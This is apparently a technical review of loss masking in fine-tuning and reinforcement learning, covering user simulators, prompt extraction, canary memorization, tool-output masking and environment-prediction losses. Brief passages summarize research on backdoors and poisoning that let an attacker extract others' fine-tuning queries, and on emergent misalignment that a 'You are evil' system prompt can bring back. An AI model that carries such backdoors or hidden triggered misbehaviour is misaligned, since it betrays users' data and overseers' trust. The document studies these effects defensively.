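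A developer who wants a model to imitate users well can invert the mask. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with the user's messages as the targets. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, and the models learned to write each user message from this summary and the conversation so far. They also learned to produce a special token where the real user had stopped writing.

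They compared the result, UserLM, with chat models instructed to play a user. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. The simulator stays in its role if it doesn't then answer its own question. The table also shows the variety of words in opening messages and an F1 score, from 0 to 100, for how well each model ends conversations where the real users did.

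| Simulator | Keeps to the user's role | Variety of opening messages | Ends conversations correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-Instruct, instructed | 63.25 | 81.31 | 3.51 |
| GPT-4o, instructed | 38.85 | 74.42 | 1.38 |
| UserLM-8b | 93.95 | 94.55 | 63.54 |
| Real users | – | 94.01 | – |

When told to act as a user, GPT-4o answered its own question in about 61% of the tests. An assistant given this instruction normally writes the user's lines as its own replies, where fine-tuning has most strongly shaped how it writes. In *Magpie*, the model instead writes after the user's marker. GPT-4o's poor scores therefore show that telling an assistant to act as a user is a bad way to simulate one, but they are weaker evidence of what the model has learned about users.

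Naous and colleagues also measured perplexity on real users' messages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Without the summaries, the perplexity was 98.29 for Llama3-8b-Base, 26.19 for Llama3-8b-Instruct and 5.60 for UserLM-8b. The instruction-tuned model predicted users' messages better than the base model, which seems to contradict Chatterjee and colleagues. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a mask, because the base model was unfamiliar with chat formats and Naous and colleagues had chosen the chat models' instructions for their low perplexity.

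User models that started from a base model predicted users' messages better than those that started from an instruction-tuned one. Among the latter, the 8B model did worse than the 1B model, with a perplexity of 27.25 against 18.45. Naous and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which often uses synthetic text, moves a model away from the way people write. If so, the change can persist through later training on a large number of users' messages.

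They then had the simulators work through 65 mathematics and programming tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 74.6 when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic because UserLM-8b reveals its request gradually and varies its phrasing more. But UserLM-8b also added demands that were not in the original task much more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%), so part of the drop may come from changes to the task.

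### Training on replies without any questions

Ordinary masked fine-tuning leaves the question in the input, so the gradient still passes through it. A more extreme version removes the question. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned two base models on the 1,030 responses in LIMA, with an empty string in place of each instruction. This is the reverse of the prompt-only training in Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments.

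They also fine-tuned models on complete examples of a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons each model won against the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. A model as good as its opponent would win 50%.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
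| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained on responses alone never saw a question with its answer during fine-tuning, yet they performed nearly as well as the models that did. This is probably because they already knew which answers go with which questions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model gives an instruction's real response a higher probability than the response to another instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning, compared with 50% for random choice.

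The base model ranks good answers correctly relative to each other, but it gives even more probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another question. Fine-tuning on responses makes answers in general more probable, so the model can produce good ones using the ranking it learned in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues found that even three handwritten rules produce some of this effect. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the text, discourage repetition and adjust the probabilities of 15 words. Combined with the Llama-2-7B base model, they won 24.4% of comparisons.

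Slightly fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses begin by restating the question, which could have taught the models to connect questions with responses. But removing most of the restatements left OLMo's result almost unchanged, at 43.3%. The models might also have seen chats in their pretraining data. Meta has not ruled this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's results are similar to Llama 2's, and its developers did not deliberately include any instruction-tuning data.

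*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An and Kim, 2024) also removes the user's marker, so each training example contains only the assistant's marker and a response. The user's marker first appears after fine-tuning, but An and Kim report that the model can still make effective use of the instruction that follows it.

For simple requests, fine-tuning seems to add little to the model's knowledge of how questions relate to answers. It teaches the model which speaker to write as after the assistant's marker, and when to stop. This probably holds less well for conversations with tools, because pretraining data is unlikely to contain many examples of a particular tool-call format. The instruction-tuned model used for comparison was also a weak baseline, because it was trained on only 1,030 examples.

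### Recovering fine-tuning questions

A model that can write typical questions might also repeat particular ones from its training data. To check, Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. They gave the 13B version its template up to the point where the user's message begins, then searched the 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each text it generated.

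The result depends on what counts as a match. When the researchers compared the texts character by character, almost none passed the usual threshold of 0.9. They then compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with a threshold of 0.95 chosen by inspecting examples. This raised the estimate at least tenfold. In one match, the generated problem is about the height of a girl named Emily who grew four inches more than her brother. The training example is the same puzzle about Emily, but with a sister instead of a brother and a different starting height.

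Such a match is a leak for a company that wants to protect its training data from competitors. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 examples that they had extracted and filtered, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the original data. The two models scored similarly on most of eight benchmarks, but the one trained on extracted data scored lower on instruction following (50.3% against 66.2%) and higher on school mathematics (78.5% against 73.8%). The same match can be harmless to privacy, because a model that reproduces the form of a medical question with invented details has not revealed anything about the patient who asked it.

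OLMo 2 may have learned the questions before fine-tuning, rather than while they were masked. Barbero and colleagues found that examples were much more likely to reappear if the pretraining or mid-training data contained similar ones, and pretraining normally puts loss on every token. The user's marker also made only a modest difference, with an average similarity to the closest training example of 0.892 with the marker and 0.857 with only the token that starts a text. A cleaner test would fine-tune two copies of a model on questions that appear nowhere in its earlier training, one with the questions masked and one without.

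Two studies of deliberate attacks compare fine-tuning with and without masked prompts. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor in an open model that lets an attacker extract the queries someone else later uses to fine-tune it. In a test on the Dolly dataset, masking the queries made extraction infeasible. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports weaker protection. In all four combinations of model and dataset, masking reduced near-verbatim extraction of instructions, but even with masking, poisoned training data increased the extraction of questions with the same meaning as the originals. Masking thus makes the exact wording of a prompt much harder to recover, but an attacker may still recover its content.

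### Secrets in the prompt and in the reply

A masked prompt can also protect a secret that appears in the reply, because the model can copy the secret from the prompt. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unmasking the Secret Code* with canaries, invented secrets that researchers plant in training data to see whether a model reveals them. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B learned to sort bank customers' queries. Some replies also contained a customer's name and a four-digit code. The prompt either showed the same code or had "redacted" in its place, and the loss was computed only on the reply.

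After training, the researchers removed the code from every prompt and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gave them. They measured exposure as

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 10{,}000-\log_2(\text{rank of the true code})$$

The maximum exposure is 13.29, when the true code ranks first. A model that has learned nothing about the code would rank it about 5,000th on average, for an exposure of 1.

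When the training prompts showed the code, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions, but it reached the maximum within 16 when the code was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads screenshots, showed the same pattern on longer codes. Its median exposure was 1.39 after 128 repetitions with the code visible, and it reached the maximum of 14.29 after four with the code hidden. This maximum is higher because the researchers ranked each code among 20,000 candidates. The models trained with the codes visible had learned to copy them from the prompt. When the prompt contained a different code, GPT-OSS-20B always copied it into the reply, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 91.2% of the time.

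Copying a token teaches the model little because each training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability. "Oslo" in the tool call has a probability of 0.90, so the increase is proportional to 0.10. If the user's message did not name the city and the probability were 0.01, the increase would be proportional to 0.99, and the model could lower the loss only by associating Oslo with something else in the conversation. Codes that the prompt showed in binary, which the model had to convert, generally led to exposures between those of codes it could copy and those of codes missing from the prompt.

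Developers who delete account numbers from customers' messages but leave them in the assistant's replies create the conditions under which the models memorized most. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure as a guarantee, because exposure also depends on factors such as when the text appears in training. In Qwen3-1.7B, moving eight repetitions of a code (hidden from the prompt) from the first fifth of training to the last raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80.

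The secret was part of the reply in all of these experiments, so they don't cover a secret that appears only in the masked prompt. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies names that appear only in the inputs, such as patients' names in hospital records. The researchers gave each model the text before a name, plus the name's first letter, and counted correct completions. After fine-tuning on discharge summaries, the count rose from 25 to 91 for Llama 3.2 1B, although the number of distinct names stayed at 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell from 83 to 48. Even a model that has never seen the records can guess some common names, so only the difference from the base model can indicate memorization. The study varies the model, language and task but not the loss mask, so it can't show how much masking would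 help.

### How masked context changes what a reply teaches

If the prompt can make a secret predictable without a change to the model's weights, it might do the same for a bad habit. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt to such training data, telling the model that it is a malicious, evil assistant. The replies in the data stay the same, and the usual mask excludes the system prompt from the loss.

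The models trained this way did not show the wider misbehaviour when tested without a system prompt or with one that described a helpful and harmless assistant. But the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, which shows that they had still learned it. Prompts about writing code, even "You write secure code," also brought it out to some degree.

The reason may be the same as for the copied codes. With the added system prompt, training raises the probability that an evil assistant writes insecure code, which was probably fairly high already. Without that prompt, training raises the probability that an assistant in general writes insecure code, which requires a larger change to the model's normal behaviour. This explanation also fits the return of the bad behaviour under a similar prompt. The method is therefore better at controlling when a trait appears than at keeping the model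 from learning it, and anyone who can write the system prompt may be able to bring the trait back.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests whether a model should be trained to predict the added context itself. The context is a single invented token that appears throughout the data of an earlier training stage. Two 120B models had the same data and settings, except that one had the token masked from its loss. After fine-tuning on risky advice, that model was markedly safer under an ordinary system prompt and kept slightly more of its general ability. The cause is not yet understood. Perhaps a model that has learned to write the token also comes to expect it in ordinary conversations, and so behaves as if the token were there.

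*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) applies masking to pretraining. A classifier marks dangerous passages, and the simplest version of the method gives them zero loss but leaves them in the context of the safe text that follows. The aim is for the model to recognise dangerous requests and respond to them safely without being able to write such material. Zero loss avoids training the model to write the passages but does not make them less probable, so the method depends on how much dangerous text the classifier misses and how much the model can infer from the surrounding safe text.

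## Why is tool output masked in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, which may include tool calls. A policy-gradient update makes the model's choices more likely in attempts with a high reward and less likely in attempts with a low reward. The tools' replies are in the same token sequence as the model's words, so a loss computed over the whole sequence also rewards and penalizes the model for what its tools returned. Masking the tool output prevents this. The mask follows from the mathematics of the policy gradient, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it is a choice that developers can argue about.

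### Deriving the rule

Let $\tau$ be a whole interaction, such as the Oslo conversation from question to answer, and $R(\tau)$ its reward. Training tries to raise the average reward, which depends on how likely each interaction is. The logarithm of that probability has one sum for the model's tokens and one for everyone else's:

$$\log P_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t\in\mathcal A}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\sum_{t\in\mathcal O}\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

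Here $q$ is the real probability that the user or the tool supplies a token. The earlier split of a transcript used the model's own probabilities in both sums because it measured how well the model predicts a finished text. This formula gives the probability that the interaction happens. The weather service returns "4 degrees, rain" because it is raining in Oslo, regardless of what the model would have predicted.

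The average reward is the sum of $P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all possible interactions. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[R(\tau)]=\mathbb E\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)\big]=\mathbb E\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t\in\mathcal A}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

The environment's sum disappears in the last step because $q$ does not contain $\theta$.

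The model influences what its tools return only through the calls it writes. A call for Oslo and a call for Bergen bring different reports, but $q$ is the probability of a report given the text so far, which already includes the call. Changing $\theta$ changes how often the model requests the Oslo report, which the call's own term covers, but it does not change what the service returns for that request. The credit for a useful report therefore goes to the call that requested it.

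The argument requires that the environment not use the parameters being trained. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to search, using a second language model with fixed parameters as the search engine. The terms for its words therefore drop out of the gradient, just as they would for a real search engine. Those terms would stay if the model wrote its own search results with the parameters being trained.

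The environment terms drop out of other parts of the loss in the same way. PPO and GRPO, two common policy-gradient methods, reuse attempts sampled from a slightly older version of the model and correct for this with the ratio of new to old probabilities. Over a whole interaction, the environment term $q$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. It also cancels in the penalty that many developers add to keep the model close to a reference model. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) accordingly masks retrieved text in both the penalty and the reward-weighted loss. Verma uses a variant called GSPO, which computes one ratio for each attempt by averaging over its tokens, so an unmasked tool reply would change the multiplier on every word the model wrote.

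### One success and one failure

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. GRPO uses the average reward of several attempts at the same question, and PPO uses a second model's estimate of future reward. Suppose a model attempts the Oslo question twice. In the first attempt it asks for Oslo's weather, answers correctly and gets a reward of 1. In the second it asks for Bergen's weather by mistake, reports it to the user and gets 0. With GRPO, the baseline is 0.5, so every token in the first attempt has a multiplier of +0.5 and every token in the second has −0.5.

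| Text | Writer | Multiplier | Effect of an unmasked update |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_weather, Oslo | Model | +0.5 | Asks for Oslo more often |
| 4 degrees, rain | Weather service | +0.5 | Predicts Oslo's real weather better |
| It is 4 degrees and raining in Oslo. | Model | +0.5 | Gives this answer more often |
| get_weather, Bergen | Model | −0.5 | Asks for Bergen less often |
| 9 degrees, cloudy | Weather service | −0.5 | Predicts Bergen's real weather worse |
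| It is 9 degrees and cloudy. | Model | −0.5 | Gives this answer less often |

The weather service's report for Bergen was accurate, but the update trains the model away from predicting it. If the model gave "Bergen" a probability of 0.05 in the call, the push on that token's score is proportional to −0.5 × 0.95, or about −0.48. If it gave "9" a probability of 0.10 in the report, the push is proportional to −0.5 × 0.90, or −0.45. The update therefore pushes down the accurate report about as strongly as the mistake in the call.

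Without the mask, the gradient contains an extra term, in which $b$ is the baseline:

$$\mathbb E\Big[(R(\tau)-b)\sum_{t\in\mathcal O}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

This term treats $p_\theta$, the model's forecast of the tool, as if it were $q$, the tool's real behaviour. It isn't zero even when the forecasts are perfect, because replies that tend to come with success have larger multipliers than those that tend to come with failure. If the weather service sometimes returns an error, and attempts that hit an error usually fail, unmasked training would teach the model to expect fewer errors than actually occur.

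The term vanishes if the replies have nothing to do with success. If both attempts had contained the same text up to the weather report and received the same report, the +0.5 and −0.5 would have cancelled. This rarely happens with a search agent, because answering correctly depends largely on finding the right passage.

Training also pushes less against a bad call over time, because the model makes the call less often as its probability falls. The push against a tool's reply doesn't weaken this way while the model keeps reaching the same point, since the tool returns the same text however low a probability the model gives it. PPO and GRPO limit each update, and in Jin and colleagues' setup, the push on a token stops once its probability has moved about 20% in the intended direction. But the next batch of attempts starts from the new, lower probability, so it can keep falling.

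The derivation shows that the extra term doesn't belong in the gradient, but not how much damage it does. That depends on how much getting worse at predicting tool output affects how the model uses it, since the two tasks share parameters.

### Three comparisons with and without the mask

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. After each search, the software added the top three passages to the context. They used PPO with a reward for final answers that exactly matched the reference. They trained each model in two separate 500-step runs, one with the retrieved passages masked and one with them included in the loss. Sun and colleagues made the same comparison with the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 base model, using simulated search results in training and Google in testing.

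Both teams measured the percentage of exactly correct answers on the same seven question sets. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the models trained with and without masking.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | +9.2 | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| TriviaQA | +7.1 | +10.3 | +2.8 |
| PopQA | +6.6 | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| HotpotQA | +10.8 | +4.3 | +2.4 |
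| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +6.1 | +2.9 | +2.0 |
| MuSiQue | +8.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Bamboogle | +12.8 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Average with mask | 43.1 | 30.3 | 36.07 |
| Average without mask | 34.3 | 26.2 | 34.53 |

Masking clearly helped the 7B model, which did better on every question set. The unmasked 3B model did slightly better than the masked one on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, although Jin and colleagues describe the masked models as consistently better. Questions in those two sets take several steps of reasoning, and neither 3B model got much more than 10% right on either set. The gap on Bamboogle was only two questions out of 125.

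The Llama model's scores on MuSiQue (13.80) and Bamboogle (15.28) are identical with and without the mask, and Sun and colleagues don't comment on this. The steps between scores imply 500 questions for MuSiQue and 72 for Bamboogle, so both versions of the model would have answered exactly 69 and 11 correctly. A tie on one small test is unremarkable, but two in the same table could also mean that someone copied figures from one row to the other. The average gain from masking is 2.2 points if both test sets are excluded.

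Even that gain is uncertain. The other five sets also seem to have 500 questions each. If the two models' errors were independent, the choice of questions alone would give the average difference a standard error of about 1.4 points. Sun and colleagues call the decline without the mask significant, but they report no statistical test. Their choice of training algorithm affected the average about as much as the mask did. With Qwen2.5-3B, three algorithms gave averages between 32.67 and 34.47.

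The larger gains in Jin and colleagues' experiment are harder to attribute to chance, but their results are also sensitive to the choice of training algorithm. With the mask in place, replacing PPO with GRPO lowered the 7B base model's average score from 43.1 to 35.0, nearly as much as removing the mask did, but raised the instruction-tuned 7B model's average by 1.1 points. Neither team reports repeated runs, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

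The direct evidence is three pairs of training runs in which models with at most 7 billion parameters answered factual questions with a search tool. The results go in the direction the derivation predicts. But the comparisons measured rewards and answers, not how well the models predicted retrieved text, so we can't tell from them whether the reversed sign after failures caused the drop. Extra noise from hundreds of surprising tokens could also have caused it.

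### When the model quotes its tools

The derivation classifies tokens by whether the model sampled them, regardless of their content. If the model copies a sentence from a search result, the copy is an action, although the original was an observation.

*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to collect the relevant information from everything it retrieved and repeat it in the original wording before answering. It masks the retrieved documents but not this repeated evidence, so that the model learns to select and use what it found. The evidence also earns a separate reward. A frozen model from a different family answers the question from the evidence, and the reward depends on how closely that answer matches the correct one.

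In the Oslo conversation, the words "4 degrees, rain" would carry no loss in the tool's message, but they would carry loss if the model quoted them as evidence. Most of the learning would come from the choice of what to quote, because once a model has begun to copy a sentence, the remaining words have probabilities near 1 and the update barely changes them.

Zhao and colleagues tested the evidence step by removing it and its rewards. The average score on the seven question sets, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 3.2 points for a 3B model and 1.4 points for a 7B model. This shows that the step and its rewards help when combined, but it is little evidence of the mask's effect. Testing the mask would require a model that writes the evidence and receives the same rewards, but has no loss on the evidence tokens.

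Some text that the software inserts looks like the model's own. When Jin and colleagues' model produces neither a valid search nor an answer, the software adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." This text is in the first person and appears among the model's reasoning, but the model didn't sample it, so by the derivation it should be excluded from the loss. Their definition of the mask mentions only generated and retrieved tokens, so it is unclear whether this text is masked.

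### How far the practitioners' rule reaches

Verma's rule is never to train on tokens the model didn't write, and he calls the result of breaking it "nonsense gradients dressed up as learning." The derivation fully supports him for the reward-weighted loss.

Verma warns against feeding another model's transcripts to GRPO, although they suit supervised fine-tuning. The gradient formula averages over interactions sampled from the policy in training, so another model's tool calls don't belong in it, even if they follow an assistant marker. A developer can make GRPO's probability ratio meaningful by recomputing the calls' probabilities under the model in training, but the samples still come from the other model. Verma treats this recomputation as a way to start training cheaply, not as a replacement for the model's own attempts.

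The derivation supports masking tool output in the reward-weighted loss, but not in an ordinary prediction loss. If every attempt earned a reward of 1 and the developer subtracted no baseline, the extra term would be plain next-token prediction of tool output, which always pushes the model toward what the tool returned. The Bergen example went wrong because the multiplier was negative. A developer can keep tool output out of the reward-weighted loss and still train on it separately with a fixed positive weight, as *ECHO* does. The derivation covers only the gradient of the expected reward, so it neither supports nor rules out this separate loss.

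Verma also argues that a model trained on tool output learns to invent it, which concerns the model's behaviour in use rather than the gradient. How likely this is also depends on the software. In Jin and colleagues' system, generation stops as soon as the model finishes a search query, and the software inserts the real results, so the model could write its own results only if it skipped the query.

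*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward to discourage such inventions. Its format rules forbid the model to write documents without searching for them, and in the second stage of training a badly formatted attempt loses 2 points, while a perfect answer earns 1. It also masks everything between the markers that open and close a block of documents, because the model is not meant to generate that text. A mask based only on the markers would also cover any document that the model invented and put between them, so the penalty couldn't act directly on the invented words, even though the model wrote them. A mask built from a record of who wrote each token, as Verma recommends, would keep those words in the loss.

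## Does training an agent to predict its environment's replies make it better?

A developer can add a separate loss for predicting the environment's replies to the usual loss on the agent's own words, even though the agent will never write those replies in use. Four studies from 2026 report that agents trained this way solve more tasks. The gains are clearest for small models that start with little skill, and they seem to depend on how strongly the added loss influences training. Some comparisons show no gain, and others show an agent that solves more tasks but solves each one less reliably.

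### A second loss beside the policy gradient

*ECHO*, from Microsoft Research, trains agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. It adds one term to GRPO's loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta;\mathcal A)+\lambda L_{\text{env}}(\theta),\qquad L_{\text{env}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal O|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal O'}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

GRPO's loss covers the action tokens $\mathcal A$. The attempt contains $|\mathcal O|$ observation tokens, and $\mathcal O'$ is the subset that the terminal itself printed. This subset excludes the warnings that the agent's software adds after a badly formed command, because the model memorized their fixed wording within about 60 training steps. The extra term uses the transcripts that GRPO has already collected, so it needs no new attempts.

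The prediction loss treats successful and failed attempts alike, while with GRPO the model often learns nothing from the failed ones. Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time and makes 16 attempts at it. The probability that all 16 fail is 0.95^16, or about 0.44. When they do, every reward equals the group's average, so every multiplier is zero. In *ECHO*'s setting with Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded. Failed attempts still contain file listings, error messages and test results, which show what the agent's commands do.

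The researchers tried seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. With lower values, the prediction loss fluctuated or rose. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into attempts whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless.

That collapse is odd, because the prediction loss doesn't directly reward dull commands with predictable replies. It raises the probability of the reply given a command the model has already chosen. The damage probably comes through the parameters the model uses both to predict replies and to choose commands.

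### Results on terminal tasks

*ECHO* trained each of three models twice for 500 steps, once with GRPO alone and once with the prediction loss added. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and a version of Qwen3-8B that others had already fine-tuned on about 15,000 terminal sessions generated by a stronger model, GLM-4.6.

The main public test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent must complete in a terminal. The researchers ran five attempts per task. The table shows pass@k, the probability in percent that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

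| Starting model | Measure | Before RL | GRPO alone | GRPO with prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | pass@1 | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | pass@5 | 4.49 | 8.99 | 13.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | pass@1 | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | pass@5 | 12.36 | 13.48 | 19.10 |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned | pass@1 | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned | pass@5 | 12.36 | 17.98 | 17.98 |

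Each model made 445 attempts, five on each of 89 tasks. Successful attempts rose from 12 to 23 at 8B and from 23 to 48 at 14B. The researchers put the standard error of a pass@1 score at about 1.5 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.1 points if their errors are independent. The gain of 2.5 points at 8B is therefore weak evidence by itself, while the gain of 5.6 points at 14B is harder to attribute to chance.

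The already fine-tuned model gained one successful attempt, from 34 to 35, and solved 16 tasks with or without the prediction loss. Its pass@3 fell slightly, from 14.38 to 13.82, although *ECHO* claims an improvement for every starting model on every benchmark. The paper suggests the loss helped little here because expert sessions teach a model both how terminals respond and which commands to choose, while the prediction loss may teach only how terminals respond. Starting from plain Qwen3-8B, the prediction loss made up about half of the lead that expert fine-tuning gave on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and nearly all of it on the team's three other tests.

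But on 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the fine-tuned model rose from 63.5% to 73.1%, as large a gain as plain Qwen3-8B's (from 54.9% to 63.7%). If the two kinds of training simply replaced each other, it should have gained little there too. With the prediction loss, the model may have learned things about the training environment that didn't carry over to Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the tasks are harder and different software runs the agent.

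The models learned to predict terminal output. The researchers measured the average loss on this output in 2,168 sessions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so the models under test had not chosen the commands. On tasks like those in training, the prediction loss lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 0.29 to 0.07, which raises the typical probability of the correct next token from about 75% to 93%. On the two sets of less familiar tasks, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. GRPO alone barely changed these averages but raised the number of tasks solved, so an agent can improve without getting better at predicting its environment.

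In a further experiment, the team continued training their strongest 8B agent for 100 steps on the prediction loss alone, with no reward and no loss on any action token. Its success rate on a set of Python-scripting tasks rose by 10.0 percentage points, from about 11%. On two other sets it rose by 3.8 and 5.2 points, and on a fourth it fell by 3.9. The researchers suspect that Python tasks respond well because a traceback or a printed value shows what to change next, while broader system tasks depend on files and processes that the terminal doesn't show.

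These are the best results reached during the 100 steps, and an average over 100 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the smaller gains may be luck. For all but the 3.8-point gain, the team had to discard attempts with invalid tool calls, because otherwise the model learned to predict its own failures. The gain on Python tasks is too large to dismiss as luck, and it shows that learning to predict replies can change which commands a model chooses.

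### Adding the loss before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues put the prediction loss into supervised fine-tuning instead. Observations make up about 45% of the 0.71 billion tokens in their terminal sessions. They fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, one with the usual mask and one with a weight of 1 on the observations. They then trained both versions with the same 135 steps of GRPO on 2,392 other terminal tasks, without any prediction loss. They tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 16 attempts per task.

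| Model and stage | pass@1, actions only | pass@1, with observations | pass@16, actions only | pass@16, with observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after fine-tuning | 4.5 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 4B after GRPO | 5.6 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B after fine-tuning | 9.2 | 7.9 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 8B after GRPO | 12.3 | 11.0 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

At 4B the two versions were level after fine-tuning, and the one trained on observations was ahead on every measure after GRPO. At 8B it was less likely to succeed on a single attempt but solved more tasks when it had many attempts. The two measures can rank agents differently because pass@1 depends on how consistently an agent solves each task. An agent that always solves one of two tasks and never the other has the same pass@1 as an agent that solves each half the time, but with 16 attempts at each task the second agent will almost certainly solve both.

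GRPO made the action-only 8B model more consistent, but the model solved 21 tasks afterward, one fewer than before, with 175 successful attempts. The model trained on observations went from solving 20 tasks to 24, with 156 successful attempts after GRPO.

The model trained on observations solved 24 tasks and the action-only model solved 21, which is a small lead. Both solved the same 19 tasks, and the other seven split five to two. If the models were equally good, seven such tasks would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. The published standard errors at pass@16, a little over one point, are probably too small because they come from resampling the recorded attempts. A task with 16 recorded failures fails in every resample, although an agent with a 5% chance of solving it on each attempt would also fail 16 times with probability 0.44.

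Testing several observation weights gives stronger evidence than comparing any single pair of scores. As the weight rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, the 8B model's pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0 to 21.3, 22.5 and 23.6, while its pass@1 fell from 12.3 to 11.4, 11.0 and 11.0. This pattern could still be chance, but it suggests that a developer can raise the weight to trade some reliability (pass@1) for coverage (pass@8).

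The clearest gain came on Aider-polyglot, a set of 225 code-editing exercises in six programming languages that were unlike the training data. After GRPO, the 4B model trained on observations solved 13.9% of them on a single attempt, compared with 9.7% for the action-only model, with standard errors below one point. Before GRPO, the model trained on observations was slightly worse, at 1.0% against 1.4%. At 8B, the lead was only 1.5 points.

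Zhang and colleagues also added the *ECHO* loss during reinforcement learning, with a weight of 0.05. For the action-only 8B model, this lowered pass@1 from 12.3 to 9.6 and raised pass@16 from 23.6 to 25.8. For the 8B model already trained on observations, it raised pass@1 from 11.0 to 11.4 and lowered pass@16 from 27.0 to 24.7. The 4B results were also mixed, as pass@1 rose from 5.6 to 5.9 in one case and fell from 7.2 to 5.9 in the other.

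This agrees with *ECHO*'s near-zero result for a fine-tuned model on the same benchmark. It doesn't contradict the gains for models without fine-tuning, because Zhang and colleagues did not test such models. They may also have used too high a weight. *ECHO*'s main text gives 0.05 for all its runs, but its list of settings also includes 0.02, apparently for runs that start from a fine-tuned model.

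### What happens to the gradients

Zhang and colleagues traced the difference between their models back to the early steps of fine-tuning, when the gradients of the action loss, $g_{\text{act}}$, and the observation loss, $g_{\text{obs}}$, became unrelated. They measured both at each saved checkpoint on the same 256 held-out sessions. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two and $r$ is the length of $g_{\text{obs}}$ divided by the length of $g_{\text{act}}$, then

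$$g_{\text{obs}}=r\,\lVert g_{\text{act}}\rVert\left(c\,\hat g_{\text{act}}+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\hat g_\perp\right)$$

where $\hat g_{\text{act}}$ is the direction of the action gradient and $\hat g_\perp$ is a direction perpendicular to it. In the pretrained model, the part of the observation gradient along the action gradient (0.83) was larger than the part across it (0.56). A step that improved the actions then also did much of what the observation loss asked for. Once $c$ had fallen to the level of noise, almost all of the observation gradient pointed in directions that training on actions would not follow.

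The ratio $r$ of the observation gradient to the action gradient stayed near 0.5 in the model trained on both kinds of token and rose to about 41 in the action-only model. Zhang and colleagues describe the rise mainly as a result of the action gradient becoming small as the model fits the recorded actions, while the observation gradient stays large.

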